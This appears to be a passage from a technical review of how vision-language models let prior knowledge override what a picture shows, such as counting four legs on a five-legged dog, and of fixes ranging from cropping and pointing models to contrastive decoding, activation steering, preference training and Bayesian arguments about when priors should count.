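Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the VLMBias pictures and asked the counting questions again. They cut the animals and logos out of their photographs with LangSAM, a program that outlines an object named in a text prompt, and also cropped the animals. They had a language model write new code to draw the flags. They used scripts to redraw the chess pieces, game boards, illusions and grids, either without backgrounds or in a form that looked very different from the original.

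The table gives each model's results before and after the change. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%.

| Model | Correct | Bias rate | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% → 40.73% | 76.79% → 39.99% | 7.19% → 19.28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.59% → 42.54% | 76.63% → 39.74% | 6.78% → 17.72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88% → 39.65% | 76.62% → 32.74% | 9.50% → 27.61% |
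| o3 | 18.50% → 35.25% | 74.81% → 34.64% | 6.69% → 30.11% |
| o4-mini | 20.25% → 32.54% | 73.66% → 28.47% | 6.09% → 38.99% |
| Mean | 17.05% → 38.14% | 75.70% → 35.12% | 7.25% → 26.74% |

The bias rate fell by 40.58 points, but only about half of that drop became correct answers, and the rest became other mistakes. o4-mini had both the lowest bias rate and the lowest accuracy, much as it did when given a hint to expect an unusual number of legs.

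Removing the background also changed how the subject looked. Cropping an animal enlarges its legs, and redrawing a flag changes the flag. The gain is an average over seven tasks, so it doesn't show how much the models improved on animals.

The main drawback of cropping is that someone has to know which part of the picture matters. This is easy when an inspector's camera always photographs the same bracket from the same angle, because one crop fits every picture. With varied photographs, software has to find the region, and it might mistake an unexpected fifth leg for background and cut it off. A person should therefore compare a sample of the crops with the full pictures.

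Words in the picture can also identify the subject. When Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name above each picture, accuracy fell most for o4-mini (6.56 points) and o3 (6.41) and least for GPT-4.1 (2.67). Covering captions, brand names and watermarks is sensible unless the question is about them. But the experiment only added names, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a user would gain by covering an existing label.

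### Giving the model a closer view

Sending a larger copy of the picture takes almost no work, but it helps only some models. On VLMBias, o4-mini improved from 17.27% at 384 pixels to 23.18% at 1,152, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 15% at both sizes.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* tests more targeted visual aids in PriVE-Tools, an extension of its benchmark. A box or contour marks the relevant region on the picture. A crop enlarges that region and removes much of what surrounds it, while a zoom panel adds the enlarged region to the full picture. None of these views includes a label or arrow that would give away the answer.

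The table shows how many points each view added or removed on altered pictures, averaged over five subject areas. The last column shows the effect of giving the model the ordinary picture as well as the altered one.

| Model | Crop: accuracy | Crop: bias rate | Zoom panel: accuracy | Zoom panel: bias rate | Ordinary picture added: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +4.5 | −4.3 | +4.2 | −4.4 | +7.8 |
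| Claude Sonnet 4 | +10.1 | −9.5 | +11.8 | −10.6 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −2.5 | +3.4 | −1.4 | +1.2 | +10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −2.2 | +2.9 | −2.8 | +3.3 | +9.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −2.4 | −0.8 | +0.5 | −5.8 | +4.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | −5.7 | −2.8 | −8.3 | −1.8 | +4.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −7.2 | +9.2 | −5.2 | +6.6 | −8.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −1.6 | +3.6 | −0.7 | +2.8 | +11.4 |

The two closed models benefited from both crops and zoom panels. The six open models lost an average of 3.6 points with crops and 3.0 with zoom panels, but gained 5.2 when they also had the ordinary picture. With the zoom panel, InternVL3.5-38B followed the prior slightly less often, but its accuracy fell by 8.3 points because it gave more unclear or off-target answers.

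Closer views helped most when the altered feature was in one place. Crops raised accuracy by 4.4 points on everyday and industrial objects. On the MRI pictures, zoom panels cut the bias rate by 10.5 points. About half of that drop went to correct answers, raising accuracy by 5.3 points, and the rest went to unclear answers. On counting, even the better of the two views lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, possibly because a crop around a bird enlarges the wings but still shows the animal that triggers the usual count.

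A model may also already attend to the right part of the image. When Vo and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-7B an altered Audi logo, the model's last layer attended strongly to all five rings, but it still answered "four". Attention is weak evidence of what a model used, but a box around the rings would probably not have helped much.

An inspector often has a photograph of a correct part for reference. In PriVE-Bench, adding a reference image raised scores by 12.1 points on counting questions but lowered them by 17.4 points on questions about whether an expected part was present. It may therefore be better to ask how many bolts each picture shows than whether a bolt is missing, though the researchers didn't test both questions on the same alteration. The benchmark's image pairs were also nearly identical apart from the alteration, so a reference taken from another angle could be less useful.

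The researchers had already located the region, so these results don't show how well a model would do if it had to find the region itself. But the prompts reminded the models of the usual fact, and the researchers turned off reasoning where they could. A current model that can reason about a crop might gain more from it.

### Letting the model use tools or think longer

Some models can write code to crop and enlarge a picture. Vo and colleagues compared o4-mini without tools with the same model in ChatGPT, where it could run Python, on the largest VLMBias pictures. Accuracy rose from 23.18% to 25.08%, and the bias rate fell from 71.03% to 68.92%.

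The model, o4-mini, used its tools on only 29.66% of the questions. It was right on 51.59% of those, so the researchers attribute the small overall gain to how seldom it used them. But the model chose when to use the tools, and it may have chosen questions that suited them. The results for animals also suggest that more frequent use would not be enough. The model used tools on 72 of the 182 animal questions (39.56%), a higher rate than average, but got only 6 of those 72 right (8.33%). It got none of the other animal questions right, so the tools did help, but very rarely.

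Longer reasoning shows a similar pattern. Vo and colleagues grouped the answers of Grok-4, o3 and o4-mini by the number of reasoning tokens that preceded them. Accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 40%, then fell, while the bias rate kept falling. Past the peak, the models gave the usual answer less often but gave other wrong answers more often. o3 did no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions.

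This doesn't show that forcing a model to reason for a certain length of time would raise its accuracy to 40%, because the models set their own reasoning length, and the questions that led to long reasoning may have been harder or of a different kind. Alzahrani and colleagues controlled whether models reasoned and found a gain of only 3.8 points. A user who pays for longer reasoning should compare several settings on the same pictures and stop increasing the length when other wrong answers become more common.

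Using a model that points to each item worked much better for counting legs. Moondream-2B, a small open model, returns a list of coordinates, and Vo and colleagues used the number of coordinates as its answer. It counted the legs correctly on 74.36% of the altered animals, compared with 2.12% for the five large models. It learned to point in training, but a user can call it as a tool without retraining anything. A person can also check its count by drawing the points on the picture and seeing whether each one is on a leg.

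Pointing did not solve every counting task. Moondream-2B scored 1.79% on the game boards and 0% on the patterned grids. Two larger models, Molmo-7B-D and Molmo-72B, can choose whether to point. They pointed 63.18% of the time when the question said "Count the legs" and 38.87% when it said "How many legs". Their average accuracy was 45.29% with the "Count" wording and 29.49% with the "How many" wording, so both are worth trying.

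### Adding lines and other visual aids

A visual aid can make a model more likely to give the textbook answer. Sun and colleagues added alignment marks and measuring grids to the size illusions in VI-Probe. They report an average gain of 6.2 points on the original illusions and a loss of 6.9 on the altered versions. Averaging their results for all fifteen models gives a gain of 6.1 and a loss of 5.4.

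Either way, the aids helped when the textbook answer was right by about as much as they hurt when it was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 4.13 points on the originals and lost 17.85 on the altered versions. Sun and colleagues think the marks strengthened the models' memory of the illusion. The marks might instead have made the models more likely to answer "the same" for any picture. Adding the marks to the controls would help separate these explanations.

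A model can also draw a useful line and then ignore it. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, gave Gemini Flash models tools for drawing lines, cropping and comparing regions. To check whether a line was straight, the models drew a straight reference line at the same height and enlarged the area around both. They usually put the reference line in the right place, but often called the original line straight even when it clearly curved away from the reference. Wang and Wang found this by reading transcripts and don't report how often it happened.

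Image compression also caused errors. It can give two patches of the same colour slightly different colour codes, or leave a grey fringe that the model mistakes for a boundary. Using the original file avoids some of these errors. The user should also decide how large a colour difference counts, because the model described two greys only one step apart as effectively the same, and most people would agree.

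Their system was an entry in a challenge at CVPR 2026, a large computer-vision conference. The rules from the DataCV Workshop (2026) banned any training, and the first task asked yes/no questions about classic illusions. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, used software to change each picture before Claude Opus 4.6 saw it. The software sorted the questions into seven types by keyword and treated each type differently:

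- For sizes, it isolated the two shapes by colour or brightness, mirrored the left one and laid it over the right one. A visible ring at the edge meant that the sizes differed.
- For colours, it cut out the areas to be compared and put them side by side on grey, or strengthened the colours of the whole picture.
- For straight or parallel lines, it added reference lines, sometimes after removing the background pattern.
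- For a diagonal line that passes behind a bar, it drew a dashed extension across the bar.

The system scored 90.48% on 630 pictures, with 98.57% on the originals and 82.38% on the altered versions. It was wrong about twelve times as often when the textbook answer was false.

The results from Zha and colleagues don't clearly support their conclusion that changing the picture works much better than prompting. A simple version of the system scored 56.67%. Better image processing raised this to 73.10%, and adding new prompts and a vote over five answers raised it to 90.48%, a slightly larger gain. Voting probably accounts for little of the second gain, since it added 3.4 points in a smaller test. It also takes five times as much computation per question.

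The prompts also gave the model a new prior. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, where Zha and colleagues mostly left the picture unchanged, the prompt named the illusion and added, "Only answer NOT EQUAL if the difference is truly dramatic; otherwise answer EQUAL." This instruction favours the textbook answer, EQUAL, whenever the difference is small. A prompt meant to make the model answer from the image alone should leave out both the illusion's name and the preference for EQUAL.

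*Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to the same task that used prompts alone. The prompt told the model to avoid estimating measurements, to separate the targets from the background, and to consider the opposite answer before deciding. The model scored 70.48% on originals and 67.62% on altered versions. The average, 69.05%, is much lower than 90.48%, but the results are more balanced across the two sets. The paper does not name the model, so the gap can't be attributed to image processing. Both papers claim second place, but the leaderboard in *Beyond Shortcuts* has a top score of only 71.67%, so the two scores may not come from the same ranking.

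According to Wang and Wang, the task did not allow systems to work out the answer by direct measurement, so the entries left the final judgement to a model. Other users don't have this restriction. If their software can isolate two circles reliably enough to overlay them, it can also measure them, so they don't need a VLM for that question.

Removing detail is another option, but it suits different pictures. Blurring can reveal a large hidden shape, but it would be a poor way to find a thin extra leg or a missing bolt. *Less Detail, Better Answers* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces some images to very low resolution so that fine texture doesn't distract the model. In *Illusory VQA* (2024), filtering pictures with animals hidden in them raised the accuracy of LLaVA, an older open model, from 32.73% to 87.91%, but lowered CLIP's from 94.36% to 88.73%.

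### Which change to try first

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work. A tester should try them one at a time on ordinary, altered and control pictures, and keep a change only if it improves the model's answers on the altered pictures without worsening them on the others.

| Step | When to choose it | What it costs | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cover names and captions | The question is not about the text | Finding the text, and perhaps hiding part of the scene | The bias rate stays the same |
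| 2. Send a larger original file | The feature is small or the copy is compressed | More image tokens | The model still fails on control images of the same size |
| 3. Crop to the feature and leave out the rest of the subject | The feature's position is known | A person or program to find it | The crop cuts off evidence, or other wrong answers replace the usual one |
| 4. Add an ordinary picture for comparison | A closely matched photograph exists | A second image for each question | The model misses known differences, or reports differences between identical pictures |
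| 5. Use a pointing model or require a tool | The parts are separate and countable | Extra calls and a longer wait | The log shows no tool use, the marks miss the parts, or the answer contradicts them |
| 6. Allow longer reasoning | Short answers follow the prior | More tokens and time | The bias rate falls but accuracy does not rise |
| 7. Add lines or overlays made for one type of question | The same comparison comes up often | Separate software and testing for each type | Ordinary and altered pictures move in opposite directions |

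For the five-legged dog, this means covering any caption, cropping to the legs and asking a pointing model to mark each one. If the marks are right but the main model still answers "four", the user can count the marks instead. If no pointing model is reliable enough for the parts in question, a person should count them.

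## Changing the model by decoding, steering and training

Anyone who runs an open model can also change how it produces an answer from an image. Contrastive decoding adjusts the model's scores for the next word, steering edits its activations, and further training changes its parameters. All three need access that companies don't usually give to closed models such as GPT-5, so the results below come from open models, most with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

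### Subtracting the scores from a distorted picture

A model relies more on its prior when it can't see the picture clearly. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, showed this with a picture of a black banana. As they added noise, "black" became less likely and the model turned to "yellow" and "green". Their method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), treats the scores from the noisy picture as a measure of the prior and subtracts them. The new score for each possible next token y is

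s_new(y) = (1 + α) s(y | V, x) − α s(y | V′, x).

Here, s is the model's raw score, V is the picture, V′ is the noisy copy, x is the text so far, and α sets the strength of the subtraction. Softmax then turns the new scores into probabilities as usual.

The table applies this to the five-legged dog, with invented scores, α = 1, and "four" and "five" as the only possible answers.

| Picture | Score for "four" | Score for "five" | Probability of "five" |
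|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture | 3.0 | 2.0 | 27% |
| Case A: noise hides the extra leg | 2.8 | 0.5 | 9% |
| Case A after subtraction | 3.2 | 3.5 | 57% |
| Case B: noise hides the whole dog | 1.5 | 1.2 | 43% |
| Case B after subtraction | 4.5 | 2.8 | 15% |

In case A, the noise lowers "five" much more than "four", so the subtraction favours "five". In case B, the model no longer recognises a dog, so "four" loses more, and the subtraction strengthens the wrong answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, state the general condition. If Δ(y) is the score for y with the clear picture minus its score with the noisy one, then "five" gains on "four" by

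α [Δ(five) − Δ(four)],

so the method helps only when Δ(five) is larger than Δ(four).

Case B is a particular risk for an image-only rule, because the model also needs the picture to recognise the dog. VCD removes what the model would answer with little visual information, but it can leave or even strengthen a prior that comes from recognising the subject. Leng and colleagues suggest blurring individual objects as a possible improvement. For the dog, blurring only the legs would be better still, but someone would have to find them first.

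VCD also has a safeguard that limits what it can correct. Before subtracting, it discards every token whose probability with the clear picture is less than a fraction β of the most likely token's, which stops the subtraction from promoting nonsense. With the usual setting, β = 0.1, if a model gives "four" 95% and "five" 4%, VCD discards "five". It therefore can't correct a model's most confident errors, however informative the noisy picture is.

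### When the subtraction helps

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on three models from 2023. It raised accuracy on POPE, the yes/no test of whether an object is in a picture, by up to 5.8 points. But they compared VCD with sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, is harder to beat. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes much of VCD's advantage on POPE to the safeguard, which removes unlikely tokens and so makes sampling behave almost like greedy decoding.

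Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, found the same in captions. They counted how many of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image.

| How the model chose each token | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% |
| VCD | 57.2% |
| Sampling with the safeguard but no subtraction | 53.4% |
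| Safeguard, with random numbers in place of VCD's adjustment | 51.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% |

Greedy decoding also did best on the two newer models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. On POPE, VCD pushed 96.5% of LLaVA's wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes". Adding the same fixed number to the score for "yes" on every question gave 86.86% accuracy, higher than VCD or either of two related methods. That number contains no information about any picture, so a gain of this size on POPE is not evidence that a method made the model use the picture better.

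Chen and colleagues avoided the problem with "yes" by asking models to choose among five objects. They used 2,000 ordinary photographs and picked some of the wrong options because those objects often appear in similar scenes. The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy when one option was correct. Without any contrast, the model scored 71.1%.

| Method | What the comparison run changes | α = 1 | α = 3 |
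|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | Adds noise to the picture | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | Adds a misleading instruction | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | Keeps only the least informative visual tokens | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | Alters visual tokens according to the attention they receive | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD corrected 62 wrong answers but changed 100 right answers to wrong ones. It moved the scores in the right direction on only 41.6% of questions, which is why a larger α made VCD perform worse. AvisC moved the scores in the right direction on 98.3% of questions and improved all four models tested, while ICD lowered the accuracy of two.

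Chen and colleagues rate ICD and SID more favourably than do Bendre and colleagues, who also tested them. The different tasks may explain this, since a general shift towards "yes" can't help a model choose among five objects. Some of the gain may also come from less randomness in sampling, because widening the correct answer's lead in probability makes the model less likely to sample a wrong one. A comparison with greedy decoding on the same questions would show how much.

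According to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), distortions that leave the model less certain about its next token generally work better. *First Logit Boosting* (2026) notes that contrastive decoding needs two runs of the model for every token, and that the picture's influence still fades as an answer gets longer. Subtracting the language prior can also make the text less coherent, according to *ClearSight* (2025).

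The questions in these tests are mostly about which objects appear in ordinary photographs. They measure how contrastive decoding affects a model that is biased toward reporting a chair beside a table, but not whether it would help the model count a dog's fifth leg. Anyone considering it for that purpose would need to compare it with greedy decoding on counterfactual images.

### Steering along a learned direction

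Steering acts earlier, on the activations from which the model computes its scores. Li and colleagues had used activation patching to find the layers that settle the choice between picture and prior. Li and colleagues then looked for a single direction in those activations that controls the choice. If h is the model's state at the last position after the chosen layer, and u is a direction of length 1, then the projection P = uuᵀ picks out the part of h that lies along u. Steering replaces that part with a fixed amount c:

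h_new = (I − P)h + cu = h + (c − uᵀh)u.

The number uᵀh measures how far the state already points along u. The value of c determines whether the model favours the picture or the prior. The edit leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged, so it should disturb little else.

To learn u, the researchers ran a model twice, once with an instruction to use the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. They copied the component along u from one run into the other and adjusted u until the second run gave the first run's answer. They did this in the fine-tuned models from the patching experiments, then used u to steer the original models. Steering does not change the original model's parameters, but finding u required some training.

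Steering with no instruction in the prompt raised average pair accuracy over six models to 37.7%, compared with 14.7% for the unsteered models with instructions. Every model improved, by between 14.4 and 34.8 points. Steering towards the picture raised the share of items on which the models preferred the visible answer from 45.7% to 54.7%, a gain of nine points for someone who only wants answers from the image. Steering towards the prior raised the share on which they preferred the usual answer from 68.9% to 77.6%.

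A random direction, applied in the same layers, gave a pair accuracy of 5.9%, slightly better than no steering. Without an instruction or steering, the model receives the same input both times and prefers the same answer, so its pair accuracy has to be zero. Li and colleagues conclude that an untrained direction disrupts the model because 5.9% is below the original 14.7%, but those two figures come from different prompts. The result still supports their main claim, because the learned direction did far better than the random one.

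The researchers learned the direction from pictures about places, times and other associations. It helped most with these subjects and with colour, and less with counts and weight. It seems to change which source the model follows more than how well it works out a number from the picture.

### Steering by subtracting two prompts

Golovanevsky and colleagues found their steering vectors without any training. They showed a model a blue strawberry and asked "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?" The difference between the activations for the two questions, averaged over many objects, gives a vector that points towards the picture:

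S = (1/D) Σ (h_this − h_most).

D is the number of pictures, and h is the output of a layer's MLP block at the last position. Adding S over a range of layers moves the model towards the visible colour, and adding −S moves it towards the usual one. Li and colleagues set the state's component along their direction to a fixed value, whereas this method adds the same vector regardless of how large that component already is.

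The table shows how often steering changed the answer as intended, counting only questions that the model had first answered wrongly.

| Model | Colour, towards the picture | Colour, towards the prior | Size, towards the picture | Size, towards the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9% | 57.2% | 66.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6% | 56.8% | 85.5% | 52.4% |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0% | 46.3% | 71.4% | 45.2% |
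| Mean | 92.5% | 53.4% | 74.6% | 41.7% |

These rates are much higher than a pair accuracy of 37.7%, but they measure something easier. Pair accuracy covers every item and requires success in both directions, while these rates cover only answers that were wrong before steering. They therefore don't measure how many correct answers steering would have spoiled. The vectors and the test questions also both came from Visual CounterFact, so the vectors may work less well on other kinds of picture.

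The best layers varied with the model, the property and the direction. In LLaVA-Next, for instance, layers 16–19 worked best for moving colour answers towards the picture, and layers 10–18 for size answers. A user would therefore have to know the kind of question before choosing the layers. The experiments didn't include counting, where models have the most trouble following the picture.

Neither team's main results include a test of general ability, so it is unclear whether a model steered towards the picture becomes worse at ordinary knowledge questions. The success of the opposite setting doesn't answer this, because that setting steers the model towards its prior.

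### Fine-tuning on one kind of conflict

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same six models on 1,136 examples about places, times and associations. Each example contained an instruction either to use the picture or to ignore it, along with the matching answer. The researchers used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters fixed.

Average pair accuracy rose from 14.7% to 52.7%, well above the result for steering. It approached 80% on places, associations and colour, even though the training examples had not covered colour. Accuracy on counts rose from near zero but stayed below those three categories, and accuracy on weight barely changed. The researchers attribute the weight result to the model having to combine the picture with a physical judgment, so learning to follow visible evidence helps little.

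Counting probably has a similar obstacle. Zhou, Zhang and Wang found the correct count at the answering position in only about half of one small model's errors. Training a model to prefer the picture can help only when the model has already formed the right count. An inspector who needs to count bolts should therefore train and test the model on counting, even if it has learned to report unusual colours.

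Much of the improvement also came from the models ignoring the image more reliably. When told to ignore it, they preferred the usual answer 88.4% of the time after training, up from 68.9%. When told to use it, they preferred the visible answer 62.5% of the time, up from 45.7%, but still preferred the usual answer on more than a third of items. Li and colleagues report no test of how the training affected ordinary questions.

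### Training on preferred pictures and answers

Preference training shows a model two alternatives and makes it favour one. The usual method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares a good answer with a bad one for the same question and picture. Luo and colleagues worried that a model could learn to distinguish the two answers using only the text. Their version, Image-DPO, keeps the question and answer the same and changes only the picture. The bad picture is a blurred, pixelated or edited copy that supports the answer less well.

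For a question Q, an answer A and a picture I, let r(I) be the trained model's probability of A divided by the original model's. The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(λ[r(I_good) − r(I_bad)]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and λ is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the answer becomes more likely with the good picture than with the bad one. A model that ignores pictures gives both the same probability, so it can't lower the loss.

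The gains on ViLP were mostly small. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 29.67% to 34.17% on altered pictures when the question began with a misleading fact, and from 37.67% to 39.33% without one. The larger LLaVA gained 2.84 points with the misleading fact and 1 point without it. Cambrian-8B gained 12.16 points with the misleading fact, but it had often failed to give the one-word answer the test required, so some of that gain may come from better formatting. Ordinary DPO with the same kinds of corrupted picture brought the smaller LLaVA to only 31%, so the new loss contributed something beyond the extra data.

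The training pictures came from other image collections, so ViLP is a fair test of transfer. Accuracy on ViLP's ordinary pictures also improved, from 71.33% to 75.00% with the fact and from 65.67% to 68.00% without it. Image-DPO therefore didn't make this model reject the usual answer when that answer was right, but it did little to stop the model from giving the usual answer when it was wrong.

Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, had much larger gains on a narrower problem. Their method, HalluVL-DPO, teaches models to reject questions about things that aren't there, such as "What is the color of the chair?" when the picture has no chair. They produced many of the good and bad answers by giving the model true or false hints about the objects present. The loss is

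L = −w log σ(λ[log r(A_good) − log r(A_bad)]),

where r now compares the trained and original models' probabilities for an answer. The weight w is 3 for pairs that clearly disagree about whether the object is there, 2 for pairs that differ less, and 1 for near-rewordings. A separate language model assigned the weights.

The table gives accuracy before and after training on 20,000 examples. The last two rows come from CP-Bench, an existing benchmark.

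| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a question that assumes an absent object | 5.85% → 84.65% | 57.96% → 82.83% |
| Says that a plausible but absent object is absent | 58.50% → 81.28% | 85.33% → 84.82% |
| Says that a present object is present | 94.85% → 84.30% | 93.32% → 92.03% |
| CP-Bench: the question's assumption is false | 0.54% → 73.51% | 19.19% → 75.00% |
| CP-Bench: the question's assumption is true | 100% → 72.43% | 87.97% → 69.59% |

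The models became much better at rejecting false assumptions, but also more likely to reject true ones. On CP-Bench, the average of their scores on false and true assumptions rose from 50.3% to 73.0% for LLaVA and from 53.6% to 72.3% for Qwen, so they had learned to distinguish the two better rather than just refuse more often. But each still failed on more than a quarter of the questions whose assumptions were true, so a model used for inspection might deny that a clearly visible part exists.

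This training mainly enforces the wording rule, which forbids answering from the question alone. It may not help with the five-legged dog, where the question contains no false assumption and the prior comes from recognising the animal. When the researchers left out one type of training pair, scores fell mostly on tests with similar questions, but leaving out pairs with conflicting object attributes lowered scores on every test. Adding more of these pairs might prepare a model for unfamiliar conflicts better than adding more questions about absent objects.

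Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for using the image. It scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding correct answers to ordinary photographs wouldn't enforce an image-only rule, because a model could answer "four" whenever it was asked how many legs a dog has and almost always be right. A developer could give the reward only when the model is right about both an ordinary picture and its altered version. The training pictures would need the same variety of changes and the same editing checks as test pictures.

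### Training models to point

Training can also teach a model to point to each part, as it did with Molmo and Moondream. Vo and colleagues compared Molmo's VLMBias results with and without pointing. With pointing, Molmo-72B's accuracy was 9.46 points higher and its bias rate 8.09 points lower. Molmo-7B-D's accuracy was 3.44 points higher and its bias rate 18.44 points lower, so when it avoided the usual answer, it mostly gave another wrong one.

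With pointing, the two models were right about the animals 82.78% to 90.11% of the time. This is the largest improvement in counting legs of any method discussed here, probably because the training taught the models to find each part, which a preference for the picture does not do by itself.

The skill doesn't seem to carry over to other conflicts. In Luo and colleagues' benchmark, 276 of the 300 questions involve unusual combinations of concepts. Without misleading facts, Molmo-72B scored 47.17% on the altered pictures, while Qwen2-VL-72B, a model of the same size, scored 53.83%. On the ordinary pictures, they scored about 82% and 83%. The models also differ in their other training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of learning to point. But it suggests that a developer should choose a pointing model for separate, countable parts and not expect it to follow the image better in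 general.

### What happened to ordinary questions

Khayatan and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on side effects, because they ran VCD and their own training on the same two models. ScienceQA consists of school science questions, while MM-Vet uses open-ended questions that combine several abilities, such as recognising objects and reading text. The last row comes from Luo and colleagues.

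| Change | Model | ScienceQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.54 → 62.67 | 38.0 → 34.6 |
| VCD | Qwen2-VL-7B | 81.06 → 81.21 | 64.6 → 66.1 |
| HalluVL-DPO, weighted | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.54 → 63.01 | 38.0 → 35.6 |
| HalluVL-DPO, weighted | Qwen2-VL-7B | 81.06 → 81.36 | 64.6 → 66.9 |
| Image-DPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | not reported | 31.1 → 32.3 |

The older LLaVA lost two to three points with both VCD and HalluVL-DPO, while Qwen2-VL lost nothing. The losses with VCD may come partly from sampling, since the researchers used greedy decoding for everything else. The two teams' MM-Vet scores for the unmodified LLaVA differ by seven points, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

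Both benchmarks mix knowledge with other skills, so a small change in the total score could hide a larger loss of factual recall. A more direct check is to ask the modified model questions without a picture, such as how many legs dogs usually have, and compare its answers with the original model's. The developer should also ask about ordinary pictures, to see whether the modified model reports unusual features that aren't there.

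Users can limit the damage by applying the change only when they need it. They can switch on VCD or steering for a single question, and load a LoRA adapter only for questions that require the image-only rule. A product that does this needs a reliable way to identify those questions.

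## Deciding when prior knowledge should count

A product that applies the image-only rule to some questions but not others needs a way to choose between them. Prior knowledge makes answers about most photographs more accurate, so ignoring it can lower accuracy. For example, when researchers told GPT-5 to set world knowledge aside, its score fell 84 points on the original size illusions, where the textbook answer is right.

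### When "four" is the better answer

The best argument for using the prior is that five-legged animals are very rare. Suppose a viewer reports "five legs" for 90% of five-legged animals and, by mistake, for 1% of four-legged ones. If b is the base rate, the share of animals that really have five legs, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a report of five is correct:

P(five legs | report of five) = 0.9b / [0.9b + 0.01(1 − b)].

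If one animal in a thousand has five legs, this probability is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.00999), or about 8%. Mistaken reports of five legs outnumber correct ones by eleven to one because four-legged animals are so much more common. A viewer who reported every sighting would be wrong about ten animals in a thousand, while one who always answered "four" would be wrong about one.

In a test set where half the animals have five legs, the same report is right about 99% of the time because the base rate is much higher, even though the viewer sees no better. "Five" becomes the better answer once more than about one animal in 91 has five legs. Answering "four" may therefore be sensible for ordinary photographs but wrong on a benchmark such as VLMBias, where every animal has an extra leg.

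This defence works only if the viewer makes mistakes fairly often, and 1% is a high error rate for a large, clear picture. If the viewer mistakenly saw a fifth leg on only one in 100,000 four-legged animals, a report of five would be right about 99% of the time, even at a base rate of one in a thousand. The prior should therefore count for less as the view improves. People behave roughly this way. In Vo and colleagues' viewing test, they gave the usual number much less often when they had longer to look. The models had clear pictures and no time limit, and still answered "four". Either they detect legs very unreliably or they give the prior too much weight.

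### Why an inspector needs the observation

Someone who asks "How many legs are visible?" wants a count of the legs seen in the image, rather than the number the animal probably has. They want that count even if it may be wrong.

At the same base rate, 100 of every 100,000 animals have five legs. A viewer who reports every apparent fifth leg flags 90 of these animals and 999 ordinary ones, so a person can find the 90 by checking 1,089 pictures. A viewer who always gives the most probable answer makes about a tenth as many errors but finds none of the five-legged animals. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure for an inspector, whose job is to find the rare cases.

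Blending the prior into the answer also hides what the viewer saw. A vet who receives the answer "four" can't tell whether the viewer saw four legs or saw five and discounted one. If she receives "five" and knows the viewer's error rates, she can apply a base rate that suits her own patients. If the answer already includes the prior, she may unknowingly count it twice.

A second look can settle many doubtful cases. Two independent reports of five legs would raise the probability from 8% to 89%. But asking the same model again doesn't give an independent report, because models tend to repeat their errors. A different model or a person would be a better check.

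### Pictures that contradict common sense

*Insight Over Sight* (Liu, Wang et al., 2024) tested nine models on unlikely scenes, such as a waitress signing a bill in a kitchen. Its benchmark, ConflictVis, has 374 generated pictures and 1,122 questions. Without the pictures, the models usually said that common sense ruled the scenes out, from 80.5% of the time for GPT-4o to 99.2% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. With the pictures, GPT-4o answered 89.9% of the questions correctly, but about 18% of answers across the models still followed common sense.

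Zero is a bad prior for an unusual but possible scene, because Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of zero however clear the picture is. Waitresses sometimes sign bills in kitchens, for example, so a sensible viewer would consider that scene unlikely but still believe a clear picture of it.

The yes/no questions were the hardest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 56.4% of them right. These questions described the unusual scene, so the correct answer was "yes", and a general tendency to say "no" would have produced the same errors. Adding "Please focus on the visual information" raised LLaVA-NeXT-34B's overall accuracy from 84.6% to 89.4%, but GPT-4o's only from 89.9% to 90.5%. Step-by-step reasoning lowered their accuracy to 67.7% and 86.1%, respectively. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models tried to explain each scene with common sense, which made them rely less on the picture.

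Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, call this kind of error "normalization hallucination". The model replaces something unusual but visible with the usual thing, whereas in an ordinary hallucination it reports something that isn't there. Their example is an X-ray of a hand with six fingers, where a competent radiologist should report six, however rare that is.

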